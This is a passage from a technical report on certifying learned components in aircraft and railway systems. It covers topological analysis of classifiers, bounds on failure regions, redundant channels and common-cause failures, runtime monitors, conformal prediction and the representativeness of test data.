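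| Midpoints of lines longer than 3.0, which the ordinary network accepts | 0.8537 to 1.5201 | 1.2876 |

The ordinary network accepts molecules whose bonds are little more than half the proper length, despite its near-perfect accuracy. This is strong evidence that a network can score well on a test and still have a badly shaped region. The local model does far better, but it still accepts some bonds that are 9% too short, thousands of standard deviations from the data. A match in topology therefore doesn't guarantee that everything in the accepted region is valid. Smith and colleagues built the local model differently from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training can produce a matching model. They describe how developers could train for a match, but had not implemented this method in 2023.

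A second example shows the opposite fault. A classifier built from 14,000 rendered images of a teapot and of the same pot without spout and handle accepts only images very close to a known picture of the plain pot. It classified the whole data set correctly but rejected blended images that looked normal to a person. The small values of *λ*ₗₒ revealed this fault.

### When distances stop being informative

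The cyclo-octane data have 24 numbers per input and a known two-dimensional structure, while a camera image has perhaps a million pixels and no known structure. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) argue in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* that persistent homology generally fails to give meaningful measurements in high dimensions because distances concentrate around a single value.

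In a square with sides of length 1, about 95% of the distances between two random points lie between 0.1 and 1, a tenfold range. If each point is instead an image of 784 random pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, about 95% of the distances lie within 0.5 of 11.4. As *t* grows, almost no points join until it approaches 11, and soon afterwards almost all of them have joined, so clusters and loops persist over only a narrow range of *t*.

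Real images are much less random, and Burfitt and colleagues accept that the method can work if the structure of interest has few enough dimensions. Smith and colleagues list the same question as a limitation. They don't know whether real data sets are dense enough to have a measurable shape, and they propose testing this on models that have worked well in practice.

Burfitt and colleagues measure the area of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes. They draw random points in a chosen part of the input space and use a fast adversarial attack to check whether a small change to each point can flip the answer. The fraction of points that flip estimates the volume of a thin layer around the boundary, and dividing by the layer's thickness gives the approximate area. For example, if 3% of random points in a unit cube lie within 0.01 of the boundary, the layer is 0.02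 thick and the area is about 1.5. The precision depends on the number of samples, regardless of the number of dimensions, but the attack can miss a nearby boundary and make the estimate too low.

On three standard image data sets, convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were more accurate when their boundaries were smaller. The relation was less stable for fully connected networks. A certifier could perhaps use the measure to compare two similar networks, but it doesn't give the error rate of either.

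### Mapper

Persistent homology reduces a data set to a list of the scales at which features such as loops appear and disappear, so an engineer can't easily tell which images a loop contains. Mapper instead produces a graph whose nodes are groups of images. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, says these graphs can often reveal patterns in the underlying shape the data came from.

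Suppose the runway finder's errors on a labelled test set range from 0 to 10 metres. Mapper could group the images as follows:

1. Choose a quantity to sort the images by, called a filter or lens. Here it is the size of the error.
2. Divide its range into overlapping bins, such as 0–2.5, 1.5–4.5, 3.5–6.5, 5.5–8.5 and 7.5–10 metres.
3. Within each bin, cluster the images by similarity. The top bin might split into images taken at dusk after rain and images that include a parallel taxiway.
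4. Draw one node for each cluster, and link two nodes if they share an image. An image with an error of 4 metres lies in two bins, so it links a cluster in one to a cluster in the other.

The graph would then show two separate branches of large errors, which a single average would hide. The engineer could follow each branch back to the images where the errors begin to grow.

Carlsson and colleagues used Mapper in this way to sort failures into kinds. They took the digit classifier mentioned above and randomly flipped 25% of the pixels in the 10,000 test images, which cut its accuracy from 99.05% to 40.45%. They then built five graphs, each from 16,000 of the 20,000 clean and corrupted images. The filters included the probability that the network gave the correct digit, and the clustering used 9,472 activations from inside the network. They found 41 failure groups in each of four graphs and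 37 in the fifth.

Three groups in one graph consisted of noisy fives that the network tended to classify as eights. In some of them, the noise seemed to close the open curves of the five. A developer can learn more from such a finding than from the error rate.

They also used the groups to correct the network. For each group, they trained a simple classifier to recognise similar images, and replaced the network's answer with the group's true digit. On 10,000 newly corrupted images, accuracy rose from 41.14% to 60.47%. They made these images by adding fresh noise to the 10,000 digits they had used to build the graphs, so the result probably overstates the benefit for unseen handwriting. The noise was also of the same kind and strength as before. A certifier would want to know whether such groups also cover failures that nobody deliberately produced. The researchers mention one such case,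 a model of temperatures in electric steel furnaces, in which groups of predictions were consistently almost 100 °C too high or too low.

### Maps of predictions

Mapper works poorly when a network has many classes. With ten classes and five bins for the probability of each, there are nearly 10 million combined bins, most of them empty. Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, found that Mapper's graph then usually split into tiny pieces. They developed a variant that starts from a graph linking similar inputs. It finds the class probability that varies most within a group, splits the group into two overlapping halves by that probability, and repeats until the groups are small. It then adds some weaker links so that few groups remain isolated.

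The variant can handle large data sets, and took 7.24 hours to map the predictions of two networks for 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In a smaller set of photographs, Liu and colleagues used the map to find a group of cars labelled "cassette player", perhaps because the photographs came from sale listings that mentioned one. On a set of Amazon products, the map showed that a network was confusing "Routers" with "Networking Products". A router is a networking product, so fixing the confusion would require better categories, and a better algorithm would hardly help.

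Finding wrong labels matters more as the target error rate falls. Liu and colleagues also searched chest X-ray data for incorrect diagnoses. Their method ranked a wrong diagnosis as more suspicious than a correct one three times out of four, a score of 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reviewers could use this ranking to decide where to look first, but they would still miss many errors if they checked only the most suspicious cases.

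The map also estimates where the network errs, without needing labels for the new inputs. It flags an input as a possible error if nearby training examples have a different label from the network's answer. In an artificial example with three classes, this estimate correlated strongly with the true errors and was a better guide to them than the network's own uncertainty. For mutations in the gene BRCA1, which can raise the risk of cancer, some of the estimated errors turned out to be wrong. Many of these involved mutations with inconclusive laboratory evidence.

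*ML Model Coverage Assessment by Topological Data Analysis Exploration* (Fakhouri, Adjed et al., 2024) applies topological data analysis to a data set and a classifier together. The method looks for underrepresented regions, where the classifier may be at risk, and the paper reports experimental evidence that it gives a comprehensive and interpretable assessment. For the runway finder, a useful result would be a list of conditions to photograph next, such as wet runways at dusk. But a region must contain at least a few images to appear underrepresented. If nobody has photographed a snow-covered runway, the shape of the data alone can't show that snow is missing, and someone would have to compare the data with the operational design domain to find the gap.

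### A volume that engineers can compute

For some learned components, engineers can state exactly what region to check and what property must hold there. In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a Toulouse doctoral thesis prepared with Airbus, Vidot (2022) examines a neural network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The network replaces physical models that are too slow to run on board. It should be monotonic, so for the same speed and weight, for instance, it should never estimate a shorter distance for a wet runway than for a dry one.

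Vidot doesn't demand that the property hold everywhere. He computes lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where it fails:

1. Divide the input space into boxes.
2. For each box, ask a solver whether any pair of inputs violates the property. If none does, the property holds throughout the box.
3. If a violation exists, ask whether any pair satisfies the property. If none does, the property fails throughout the box. Otherwise it fails in part of the box.
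4. Divide the partly failing boxes into smaller ones and repeat.

The boxes that fail completely give the lower bound, and adding those that fail in part gives the upper bound. If 2 of 100 equal boxes fail completely and 6 fail in part, the property fails in at least 2% and at most 8% of the space. Cutting the 6 boxes into quarters gives 24 smaller ones, each covering 0.25% of the space. If 5 of these fail completely and 7 fail in part, the bounds tighten to 3.25% and 5%.

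The solver covers every input in a box, including the ones nobody would think to test. It can do this because each neuron in the network has two modes, passing on a positive value unchanged or replacing a negative one with zero. The solver treats each neuron's mode as a yes-or-no variable and the rest of the network as linear equations. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron, so the method suits small networks with few inputs.

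Vidot also records where the violations lie, and argues that a network with known weak regions could still be certifiable. The aircraft could switch to a conventional function whenever its speed and weight fall in one of those regions. This seems the most practical use of a volume in any of these works, because the system can act on the location even if no one knows the failure probability. The method requires a property that engineers can write down, and they have none for runway finding.

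### From a volume to a probability

None of these methods produces the number in Ledinot and colleagues' target, an error probability per inference. Let *B* be the region in which the network is dangerously wrong, and *q(x)* the density of the operational profile at input *x*. The volume of *B* and the error probability are then different integrals over the same region:

$$\mathrm{vol}(B)=\int_B dx,\qquad p=\int_B q(x)\,dx$$

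The two are proportional only if every input is equally likely. If the boxes that violate Vidot's property cover 5% of the space but represent very heavy aircraft at very high speed, they might account for 1 landing in 10,000. An operator with short runways and full aircraft might encounter them in 1 landing in 5. Checking the property also doesn't show how serious the network's errors are. An estimate that is a centimetre shorter for the wet runway violates the property but is harmless, while a network can satisfy the property and still underestimate every distance by 300 metres.

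In high dimensions, a region's volume is an especially poor guide to how often inputs in real use will fall in it. The largest ball that fits in a 24-dimensional cube touches every face, yet it fills only about one nine-billionth of the cube's volume. Inputs from real use may occupy a far smaller share, so a network could be right on 99.999% of the volume and wrong on every image a camera delivers.

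Dong and colleagues supply the missing step by multiplying each cell's error probability by its share of use, but this again requires estimating how often rare conditions occur, which is difficult. A team could avoid estimating the whole profile by proving that the network is right throughout some region *G* and then bounding how often inputs fall outside it. To show that fewer than one image in 100,000 falls outside *G*, the team would need as many independent images from use as for a direct test without errors, and all of them would have to lie inside *G*. However, a program can check whether an image lies in *G*, so nobody would have to label the images.

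## The case for redundancy, monitoring and development assurance

The methods described so far all try to establish how reliable the learned component is. Many engineers doubt that this is necessary for a safe system. Aircraft already fly with pumps and sensors that fail far more often than once in a billion hours, because a spare takes over or a monitor switches the faulty unit off. On this view, the runway finder may err fairly often, as long as other systems on the aircraft catch its errors in time and its developers followed a disciplined process.

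### What a second channel buys

Suppose the aircraft carries two separately trained runway finders and abandons the landing whenever they disagree. If each gives a dangerously wrong position on 1 approach in 1,000, and they fail independently, both are wrong on 1 approach in a million.

But suppose a tenth of their failures have a common cause, such as a low sun that defeats both networks. Engineers call this share the common-cause fraction, *β*, and calculate the probability of a joint failure as

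$$P(\text{both fail})=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *β* at 0.1, the sun causes a joint failure on 1 approach in 10,000, and coincidental failures add less than 1 in a million. Joint failures are therefore about a hundred times as common as they would be if the networks failed independently. Adding a third network hardly reduces the rate if the sun makes that one fail too.

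### An obstacle detector for freight trains

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked through a complete example. Their project, led by Airbus, was meant to cover automatic taxiing, take-off and landing. They lacked specifications and data for that, so they studied driverless, unstaffed freight trains on open track, where people and cars can get in the way.

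Peleska and colleagues confine machine learning to perception. A conventional control computer controls braking by fixed rules. If an obstacle is far away, it slows the train to give the track time to clear, and if the obstacle is too close for the ordinary brakes, it applies the emergency brakes. Existing signalling keeps other trains away. Engineers can certify these conventional parts under the European railway standards. Those standards give no guidance on machine learning, so for perception Peleska and colleagues use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when a system works as designed. They limit their claim to speeds up to 120 km/h because they found no reliable evidence for obstacle detection at higher speeds, and they consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

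Each detection module has two channels, each with its own camera and processor. One channel runs a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. If only one channel reports an obstacle, a voter reports the obstacle and raises a fault flag. Apart from rare faults in the voter, sensors and wiring, the module misses an obstacle only when both channels do.

To estimate how often the network misses an obstacle, the group divides the possible images into classes derived from the mathematics of the network's layers. All images in a class contain the same types of obstacle, and the network gives them all the same answer, right or wrong. The testers then draw independent images until every known class has at least one, and repeat this several times to estimate how often an image falls into a class of missed obstacles. To this estimate they add the probability that an image belongs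 to a class not yet found, counting all such images as misses. That probability shrinks as testing continues, because a class that holds 1% of images has only about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 draws.

By 2023, they had tried the class-finding step only on MNIST digits, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed. The hazard calculation therefore uses assumed error rates. It assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, which is plausible because published miss rates for both kinds of channel are at least 2%. It also assumes that the train encounters an obstacle or degraded images twice in 24 hours. The calculation uses a limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, from the second-strictest of four railway safety levels, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

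The table follows their calculation for independent channels and adds a variation in which the miss rate depends on light. In the variation, each channel still misses 4% of obstacles on average, but it misses 2% in good light and 22% in poor light, where a tenth of obstacles appear. Within each lighting condition, the channels fail independently.

| Detector | Missed per hour, fully independent | Missed per hour, poor light affects all channels |
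|---|---|---|
| One channel | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module (two channels) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three modules | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

With three independent modules, the detector beats the limit by a factor of about 300. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), a shorter account of the same analysis, concludes that the detector deserves high confidence even with realistic machine-learning errors. In the variation, the same six channels miss the limit by a factor of nine, although their average accuracy is unchanged and no two of them share a part.

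Peleska and colleagues expect the cameras to detect thick fog or a snowstorm, because the images lose all discernible shapes. The train then stops. Ordinary dusk would probably not trigger such a check.

The design can also cause false alarms, because the train makes an emergency stop whenever the three modules disagree. At ten images a second, six channels produce 216,000 answers an hour. If each answer had a one in a million chance of being a false alarm, and the voter acted on single images, the train would stop unnecessarily about every five hours. Peleska and colleagues suggest accepting two votes out of three once the channels have improved.

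### Whether separate networks fail together

Peleska and colleagues propose a way to test whether two channels are independent. For each test image, an algorithm marks the pixels that led each channel to its answer. One channel might recognise a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of marks are associated. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. If they aren't, the group concludes that the channels also miss obstacles independently.

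That doesn't follow, because darkness can hide the wheels and the grille at once. The test may also be too strict, because two good detectors should both mark pixels on the obstacle wherever it appears, so their marks should be associated.

Measuring errors directly is more informative. For vision networks, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concluded from preliminary results that engineers cannot assume independence, even when the networks use different data sources. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested models on tabular data and found that every correlation between their errors was positive, with a strong correlation between two neural networks.

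Most recent measurements come from language models:

- *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems. The correlation between two models' correctness ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, where 0 means no association and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same problems.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3.
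- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

A voter would accept such shared wrong answers. If two channels each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation *φ*, they fail together with probability *p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.38 makes the probability of joint failure about 1 in 2,600, compared with 1 in a million if the failures were independent. Correlations from calculation problems may not carry over to rare errors in camera images, but they don't support assuming independence. The link between accuracy and agreement also suggests that pairing better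 networks might add less protection through redundancy.

Combining a network with conventional software, as the railway design does, may reduce the overlap, but conventional programs share failures too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of a program. A million test inputs produced 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

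Different types of sensor offer more diversity than different networks using similar cameras. Direct sunlight, for example, blinds a camera but leaves radar unaffected. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns, however, that redundancy alone may not be enough when conditions degrade several sensors at once, or when frozen or late data corrupt the inputs before the software combines them.

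### Runtime monitors

Bensalem and colleagues' runtime monitor checks the network's internal responses. The monitor in *Failing to Learn* (2017) instead checks a car detector's output by tracking cars over time and comparing the two views of a stereo camera. It reports a probable miss where these cues indicate a car that the detector did not find. False detections that come and go can cause false alarms.

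Suppose the runway finder is wrong on 1 image in 100,000, and its monitor catches 99% of these errors but raises a false alarm on 1 correct image in 1,000. Undetected errors fall to 1 in 10 million images. But a three-minute approach contains 1,800 images, so the pilot can expect almost two false alarms per landing, and only about 1 alarm in 100 is genuine. If a single alarm triggered a go-around, limiting needless go-arounds to 1 in 1,000 approaches would require a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1.8 million images.

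The 99% is also hard to establish. To show at 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 error in 100, testers need to see it catch 299 independent errors without a miss. If the network errs on 1 image in 100,000, collecting that many errors takes about 30 million images. Testers can produce errors faster by corrupting images, but then they have to show that the monitor catches natural errors equally well. A monitor trained on the same images as the network may be weakest on the errors it most needs to catch.

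### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction puts a range around each of the network's answers, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the range is too wide for a safe landing. For the runway finder, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Collect 999 labelled images that played no part in training, and record the size of the network's error on each.
2. Sort the errors and take the 990th smallest. Suppose it is 3 metres.
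3. In service, report the network's position plus or minus 3 metres.

This range contains the true position with a probability of at least 99%. The new image's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks among all the errors, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. In general, with *n* calibration images and a permitted miss rate *α*, the method takes the error *q* at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, and

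$$\Pr\big[\,|e(x_{\text{new}})|\le q\,\big]\ge 1-\alpha$$

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The method works for any network and any distribution of images. More refined versions divide each error by an estimate of the image's difficulty, so the range widens on hard images.

The theorem requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration images and the new one is equally likely. Images from an airport missing from the calibration set break this condition, as does a camera knocked out of position. Consecutive images from one approach also break it if the calibration images come from separate approaches.

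The guarantee is also an average over all images. If haze affects 1% of them, the range could miss the true position in every hazy image and still contain it in 99% of images overall. Developers can calibrate separately for haze if they have enough hazy images, but they can't do this for conditions nobody thought to distinguish.

Small miss rates require large calibration sets. For *α* = 1 in 100,000, the method needs at least 99,999 images, and with exactly that many, the range is the largest error among them. The zero-failure bound requires about three times as many because it adds 95% confidence in the result from the particular sample.

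### The industrial view of development assurance

Monitors and spare channels deal with errors in service, while development assurance is meant to prevent them. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, accept that the traditional development assurance process is not enough on its own. They favour extending it to data and training, and want American and European authorities to accept a common standard.

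The main example is a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function because it matters little for safety. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function has assurance level D. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, so this is a precedent, though at the lowest level that carries any safety requirement.

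The people and equipment around the network influenced its assurance level in this case, but did not reduce the work required at that level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relaxes assurance merely because a network is a small part of a larger system. EASA will initially refuse learned components at levels A and B. The joint industry standard, whose first edition was planned for mid-2026, was to cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. The FAA also objected that the draft standard emphasised the development process over evaluation of the finished product. Neither authority therefore treats disciplined development as sufficient for the most critical functions.

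### Whether architecture can close the gap

Ledinot and colleagues deny that fault-tolerant architecture and development assurance can make up for the reliability ceiling. With their figures, that conclusion depends on *β*, the fraction of failures that have a common cause. If the ceiling is 1 error in 1,000 and the target is 1 in 100,000, two fully independent networks would have a joint error rate ten times lower than the target. If a tenth of their failures had a common cause, the joint rate would be about ten times higher than the target. The pair meets the target only if *β* is at most about 0.9%, far below the correlations measured between language models.

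Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also doubt that the failure probabilities of separate channels can be multiplied. They accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones but, like Butler and Finelli, see no feasible way to validate independence at the level needed for claims of extreme reliability. Some situations are hard to interpret, and every channel may fail in them. Combining channels can also introduce new errors. In the 5.6 seconds before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its radar and lidar (a laser sensor) classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown". The sensors kept detecting her, but the software never established her path.

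Bloomfield and Rushby would instead rely on guards, which are components that check what the learned part does and override it when necessary. The guards they trust most are conventional ones that engineers can understand and verify. For example, conventional navigation can detect when a drone leaves its permitted airspace, and conventional guidance can bring it back.

Such a guard also lets an assessor multiply probabilities more safely. Suppose the network fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and the assessor is 99.9% sure that the guard contains no fault. The probability that the system fails is then at most 1 in a million per demand. This calculation assumes that a fault in the guard would give no reason to expect a worse network. It doesn't require independent failures, because a faultless guard never fails, however hard the situation.

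Perception is again the main difficulty. To check a car's manoeuvres, a guard has to locate pedestrians, which usually requires machine learning. A conventional guard such as automatic emergency braking is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems gave some protection against running into the car ahead, but none when cars met side-on at an intersection.

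The proposed solution is to layer defences as nuclear plants do. An operational system runs the reactor, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, a second learned system with its own perception could serve as the limitation system. It would only have to be shown to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. Ordinary testing can support that claim, which is much weaker than the claim that the second system fails independently of the main one.

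Bloomfield and Rushby describe a feasible test programme for the conventional backup. If an assessor is 95% sure that the backup has no faults, then under conservative Bayesian inference *n* failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10*n* more. A fleet expected to operate for 100,000 hours in its first year would need 10,000 hours of testing, and experience from that year would support the prediction for the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the estimated risk stays tolerable throughout. The assessor's 95% confidence must come from understanding the design, so they wouldn't apply the argument to the network itself.

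Some of the facts in dispute between these positions can be measured. For Ledinot and colleagues' target, a team could run both networks on 300,000 independent labelled images from the operational profile. If the networks never failed together, the pair would meet 1 error in 100,000 at 95% confidence, and redundancy would have closed the gap for that system. Starting from one network's failures would not reduce the testing, because showing that the other network shares fewer than 1% of them takes 299 failures, and finding those takes about 299,000 images. Redundancy can therefore make a system safer without reducing the testing needed to demonstrate it. With object detectors, the team would also have to define a joint failure, since two detectors may miss different objects in the same image. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes new metrics for combined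 detectors.

No practical test can count joint failures against a limit near 1 in a billion, so the claim depends on whether the function has a conventional guard. At an airport with a radio landing beam, an ordinary receiver could check the network's runway estimate and trigger a go-around. The network is more useful to operators at airports without a beam. There the guard might compare the network's output with a satellite position and a surveyed map, but if that position is accurate and dependable enough to guard the landing, the autopilot may not need the network.

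## Whether the test data represent operation

To show that two runway finders rarely fail together, a team needs about 300,000 independent labelled images drawn from the operational profile. The zero-failure bound for a single network and the final check on a surrogate need the same kind of sample. Real test sets fall short of this because successive frames look alike, some labels are wrong, operating conditions change after the test, and rare conditions are missing from the data.

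### Successive frames

Suppose the team records its 300,000 images as 3,000 runs of 100 consecutive frames. Let *ρ* be the correlation between errors in the same run, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every run is either all right or all wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on drawing many answers from one model, derives the usual correction for correlated samples. Applied to runs of *m* frames, it makes *n* frames worth

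$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With runs of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the 300,000 frames carry the information of about 5,900. A test without failures then supports an error probability of about 5 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, but when errors are rare it also gives the worst case for a test without failures. When one frame is wrong, each of the other 99 frames in its run has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Errors therefore come in groups of about 50, and the test has about a fiftieth as many chances to include an error. If the groups vary in size, there must be more of them, so a test without failures is stronger evidence than the formula implies.

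A clean test also contains no errors from which to measure *ρ*. The team could measure how strongly small, harmless position errors persist from frame to frame, but dangerous errors may cluster differently. The safe course is to assume a correlation of 1 and count each run as one test. The 3,000 clean runs then support a claim of 1 in 1,000, provided the runs are independent.

Measurements from other kinds of video show how much the correlation can vary. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026) tracked the quality of rendered images in two clips, and about 6 consecutive frames were worth one independent frame in one clip and about 47 in the other. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) scored models that predict what happens next in a video on 27,000 trials from 704 videos. Resampling whole videos instead of single trials widened the confidence intervals by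 a factor of up to 2.12, so in the worst case the 27,000 trials were worth about 6,000 independent ones.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), assumed that in driving, frames less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and little correlation remains after ten metres. They call this assumption ad hoc, and it would not carry over to the runway finder. The aircraft covers seven metres between images, so under it most images would count as nearly independent, even though the runway, the haze and any dirt on the lens stay the same for the whole approach.

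Taking one image from each approach removes that problem but leaves a larger one, the correlation between approaches to the same airport. If the 300,000 approaches are spread evenly over 30 airports, each airport contributes 10,000. A correlation of only 0.01 between approaches to the same airport then makes the whole set equivalent to about 3,000 independent images. This reduction applies if the 30 airports are meant to represent others, but not if the aircraft will only ever use those 30, in the same proportions.

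The team should still keep the frames it leaves out of the count, because they show how long errors last. In simulated tests of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the vehicle in more than about 75% of frames didn't prevent any more collisions, and that the length of the gaps in detection mattered much more.

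### Wrong labels

Suppose the network is wrong on 1 image in 100,000, but 1 label in 1,000 is wrong. In 300,000 images, the team can expect 3 network errors and 300 wrong labels. They would count about 303 disagreements, an apparent error rate of about 1 in 1,000. A network ten times worse would produce about 330, and the count varies by chance by about 17 in either direction, so the team can hardly tell the two networks apart with this test.

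If people review all 303 disagreements, they can sort the network's errors from the annotators'. But they will miss the images on which both are wrong in the same way, such as a truck so faint in haze that the annotator and the network each call the runway clear. To show by random re-inspection that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the agreements are shared errors, reviewers would have to look at another 300,000 images and catch the errors that the annotators missed. For runway position, the team can get more reliable labels by calculating the position from a ground survey and a precise satellite record of the aircraft's path, neither of which gets worse in haze.

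Audits of standard data sets have found far more than 1 wrong label in 1,000. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated images from four collections that researchers use to train and score object detectors. At least eleven people judged each object's class. Experts then searched 500 or 600 images from each collection for objects missing from both the old and new labels. The last column counts only missing objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with at least 80% agreement.

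| Data set | Objects missing from old labels | Objects missing from new labels | Large, clear objects missing, relative to number of old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| KITTI (streets) | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |

The KITTI figure of 41.5% depends partly on convention, because it includes objects in regions that the original annotators deliberately marked "don't care". Even so, the last column starts at 24 in 1,000, and careful re-annotation still missed at least 38 objects in 1,000.

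New labels can also change which network scores highest. On KITTI, the detector YOLOv8-L scored 74.7 out of 100 with the old labels and 26.7 with the new ones, while Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. But Penquitt and colleagues found the rankings largely stable across all four collections.

Their results also support reviewing every disagreement. The boxes that the detector drew and the old labels lacked included at least 98% of the label errors, although at most about 2% of these boxes were label errors. The best automatic alternative, which ranks boxes by the detector's confidence, found between 44% and 62% of the errors at its best setting. The same group's earlier paper, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), covered only KITTI's pedestrians. It reported that at least 18% of the labels were missing or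 inaccurate, and that even the best detection methods missed up to 66% of these errors.

Labelling is expensive too. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that labelling a street image costs between €0.78 and €22.50 at German wages, or about €230,000 to €6.8 million for 300,000 images. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a cheaper method, which combines human labels with machine labels for many more frames and accounts for the similarity between frames from the same recording. The method would save little at an error rate of 1 in 100,000, because people would still have to label enough images to catch the machine's rare mistakes.

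### Changes in use

A test set can be independent and correctly labelled but still represent the wrong conditions. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured the effect of location in NAVSIMv1, a benchmark that scores the paths driving networks plan for recorded street scenes. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They trained each network twice, once on the original data and once on data from separate areas, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. Most of these scenes were in places that training drives in the original data had passed through.

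| Network | Score, original training data | Score, separate areas | Complete failures, original | Complete failures, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

Average scores fell by only a few points, but complete failures, which matter more to a certifier, about doubled for two of the networks. The drop in scores was concentrated in places that a training drive had passed through. For DiffusionDrive it was 6.9 points in those places and 0.7 elsewhere, which is strong evidence that the networks memorized locations. They also predicted roads that were not visible to any camera.

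Löwens and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in *Driving on memory* (2026). They removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in scores on a benchmark that includes computer-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes, two networks lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. It is still unclear whether memory of a place helps on rendered scenes.

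Memorizing places isn't always a fault. If an operator flies only to airports in the training data, familiar airports are the right ones to test on. The resulting figure doesn't apply to a new airport, and it may stop applying to a familiar one if the airport moves a runway threshold. In the driving study, some networks reproduced the memorized layout even where the cameras showed a different one.

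*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes a check for this kind of overlap in which developers deliberately move some test images into the training set. The detector's score rises sharply if the original split was clean but hardly changes if it was already contaminated, though a detector with little room to improve might also show little change.

When only the mix of conditions changes, the team can reweight a bound as well as an estimate. Let *w* be the number of times as common a condition is in use as in the test. The error probability in use is the test average weighted by *w*, and it can't exceed

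$$p_{\text{use}}\le w_{\max}\,p_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose 1% of the 300,000 test images are hazy, and an operator meets haze in 20% of images. Hazy images then have the largest weight, 20, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 becomes 20 in 100,000. A test without failures can't give a tighter bound, because all the remaining errors might occur in haze, and only 3,000 of the images show it. If the test contained no haze, the weight would be infinite and there would be no bound.

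Like any reweighting, this fails if the network's error rate within a condition changes. The team must also know the weights. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list what statisticians require before they reweight a sample that nobody drew at random:

- The recorded information fully determines how likely each image was to get into the sample.
- Every image in the population had some chance of getting in.
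- Given that information, including one image doesn't affect the chance of including another.
- A census or a good random sample supplies the same information for the population.

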